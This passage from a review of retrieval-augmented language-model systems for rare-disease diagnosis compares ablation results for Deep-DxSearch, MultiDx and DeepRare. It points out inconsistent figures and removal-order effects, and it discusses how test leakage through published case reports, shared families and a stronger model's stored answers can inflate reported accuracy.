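Zheng and colleagues removed the sources one after another and measured how many points of top-1 accuracy each removal cost. They report the figures for rare diseases twice, and the two sets don't agree:

| Source removed, in this order | Common diseases | Rare diseases, main text | Rare diseases, supplementary analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
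| Disease profiles | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Patient records | 5.5 | 4.1 | 17.5 |

Patient records help most in every comparison, but the estimates of their effect for rare diseases range from 4 points to over 17, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The order of removal also affects the result. When the literature was removed, the profiles and records could still compensate, so the result may understate how much the literature helps. The records were removed last, when no other source was left to replace them. Removing each source separately from the full system would have made the comparison fairer.

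PubMed, Wikipedia and the textbooks were removed together, so these figures can't separate their effects. Together they added roughly 1 to 3 points. Retrieving and condensing their text took 12.6 of the 31.8 seconds that the full system needs per patient.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, condenses the retrieved text before it reaches the diagnosing model, MedGemma. Removing this step lowered performance on rare diseases by 5.6 points, about twice the further drop from then removing the literature itself. Either MedGemma handles raw search results poorly, or the larger model helps by choosing well what to keep. The quality of the summary could matter just as much in MEDDxAgent.

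### Adding the sources instead

In *MultiDx*, by contrast, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) added each kind of help separately to DeepSeek-R1, which avoids the problem of one source making up for the absence of another. Their 300 test patients come from published case reports, and their database holds 13,092 solved cases of the same kind.

MultiDx produces four lists of suspected diseases and then has the model merge them. One list comes from the patient's history after the model has sorted it into complaints and test results, with nothing added. Another uses the ten most similar cases, as judged by matching words. A third uses single steps of reasoning from earlier cases that mention the same medical terms, and the last uses a web search in which the model plans its queries and visits pages. The table shows accuracy in percent:

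| | Top-1, all patients | Top-5, all patients | Top-1, disease in database | Top-1, disease not in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 36.0 | 41.9 | 45.9 | 30.0 |
| Sorted history | 37.9 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 29.2 |
| Similar cases | 39.3 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 27.6 |
| Reasoning steps | 38.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 | 29.0 |
| Web search | 41.6 | 55.3 | 51.1 | 32.6 |
| All four (MultiDx) | 42.0 | 57.7 | 50.4 | 33.8 |

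Retrieving similar cases helped when the database contained the patient's disease and hurt when it didn't. The same pattern appeared in MEDDxAgent on a much larger scale. The differences here are about four patients in each group, so they would prove nothing without that earlier result. Web search helped in both groups, as expected from a source that isn't limited to a fixed set of cases.

The gains reported for all patients are inconsistent with those for the two groups, though, because an overall gain must lie between the two group gains. Similar cases changed accuracy by +3.0 points in one group and −2.4 in the other, but by +3.3 overall. Web search (+5.2 and +2.6, but +5.6 overall) and the full system (+4.5 and +3.8, but +6.0 overall) have the same problem. The baseline of 36.0% is probably too low, perhaps because it comes from a different run. Judging by the two groups, web search adds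 around 4 points of top-1 accuracy and similar cases add close to nothing.

The top-5 gains look more impressive but probably overstate the benefit of the retrieved knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 alone ranked the correct disease first for 36.0% of patients and anywhere in the top ten for only 44.2%. For Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, the figures were 28.4% and 29.5%. Scores this close together suggest that the unaided models often named very few alternatives. Sorting the history, which adds no knowledge, raised DeepSeek-R1's top-5 accuracy by almost 5 points. Some of the 13-point gain from web search probably comes from longer lists as well.

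DeepRare goes further than MultiDx in combining sources. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a central model that directs over 40 tools. The model collects articles, guidelines and cases of similar patients, drafts a list of diagnoses, and searches again for evidence for or against each one. If it rejects them all, it starts another round. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in an average of 57.2% of cases across seven public patient datasets, compared with 33.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, the best of the other methods tested.

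DeepRare led Claude by 24 points, but it also matches similar patients and runs specialized analyses of their findings, and Claude had neither. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the lead comes from reading the literature.

### When the search can find the patient

Many of the test patients in these experiments come from published case reports. A case report usually names the disease in its title, so a search for the patient's findings may return that same report. The model then reads the diagnosis instead of working it out. This wouldn't happen with a new patient, whose case has not been published.

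DeepRare did better on published cases than on hospital patients, as it would if there were leakage. On MME, whose 40 patients come from research papers, it ranked the correct disease first in 78% of cases according to the paper's text, or 70% according to a figure caption. The figure was 29% for rare-disease patients from a Boston hospital and 58% for those from Xinhua Hospital. Zhao and colleagues explain the gap by saying that published cases tend to be typical and well described, which must be true to some extent. But the second-best method on MME was PubCaseFinder, which matches patients with case reports in PubMed. Language models generally beat such programs, so its high rank is what one would expect if it could find some of the MME patients' own articles. The hospital results are the safer guide to how DeepRare would do in practice.

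In MultiDx, Deng and colleagues blocked sites where the web search might find the answers, such as PubMed and Hugging Face, which hosts datasets. This surely removes the easiest route to the answers. But the test cases come from open-access reports, which are normally also on the journal's own website and often in other archives. If the block covered only the best-known sites, the search could still reach some of these copies. Because PubMed was blocked, the gain from web search in MultiDx also did not come from PubMed.

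Deep-DxSearch has two possible leaks. One is its collection of 23.9 million PubMed abstracts. Thousands of the system's training and test cases come from articles in PubMed Central, and Zheng and colleagues don't describe removing those articles' abstracts from the collection. This leak can't explain most of the system's accuracy, because removing the literature altogether lowered accuracy by only a few points. But it could well explain some of those points, which are the only part of the result that concerns PubMed and Wikipedia.

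About 62% of the patient records come from published case reports, drawn from a dataset of 250,000 patients in 167,000 articles. Many articles therefore describe more than one patient, often relatives with the same inherited disease. If patients are split at random between the test and the records, a girl can be in the test while her brother is in the records with his diagnosis.

Zheng and colleagues checked for this by removing the records most similar to each test patient. A similarity cutoff of 0.90 removed 1.2% of the records used for rare diseases. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.3% on RareBench and by 0.1 to 1.9 points on the five other datasets. They call the effect negligible, which is fair for those five but not for RareBench, where the drop means that the system relied heavily on a few close matches.

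Some close matches are legitimate rather than leaks. Two unrelated people with Wilson disease may both have tremor, low ceruloplasmin and a brownish ring in the eye, and similar-case retrieval is meant to find one when diagnosing the other. Removing all close matches discards these legitimate ones too, so the true accuracy on RareBench probably lies between the two figures. Separating patients by article and by family would settle where it lies.

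The cleanest approach is the one in *DynamicDx*, where Li and colleagues removed each patient's original case report from the search results.

### Copying from a stronger model

Leakage is most severe when the knowledge source consists of answers to the test. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* reports that retrieval raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on rare diseases from 47.9% to 79.3%, one of the largest gains for any real disease list. The test had 121 descriptions, one for each disease in China's first official catalog of rare diseases.

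ChatGPT-4o had already diagnosed the same 121 descriptions, 109 of them correctly. The researchers split its saved answers into 121 blocks, one per description. For each description, the retriever added the closest block to Qwen's prompt. For most descriptions, this block was ChatGPT-4o's answer to the same description, so Qwen only had to repeat it. Qwen's main diagnosis matched the one in the retrieved block in 104 of 121 cases.

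The published test statistic implies that Qwen got 41 descriptions right only with retrieval and 3 right only without it. One of the three was a glycogen storage disease, which Qwen missed with retrieval even though the stored answer was correct. Qwen was also wrong wherever ChatGPT-4o had been wrong.

The researchers wanted to know whether a small model would stick to what it retrieved, so keeping the errors made sense. But the result can't support searching the medical literature, because PubMed doesn't contain a stronger model's answer to the same description. Building this knowledge base for a new patient would require first asking ChatGPT-4o for the diagnosis, which would make Qwen unnecessary.
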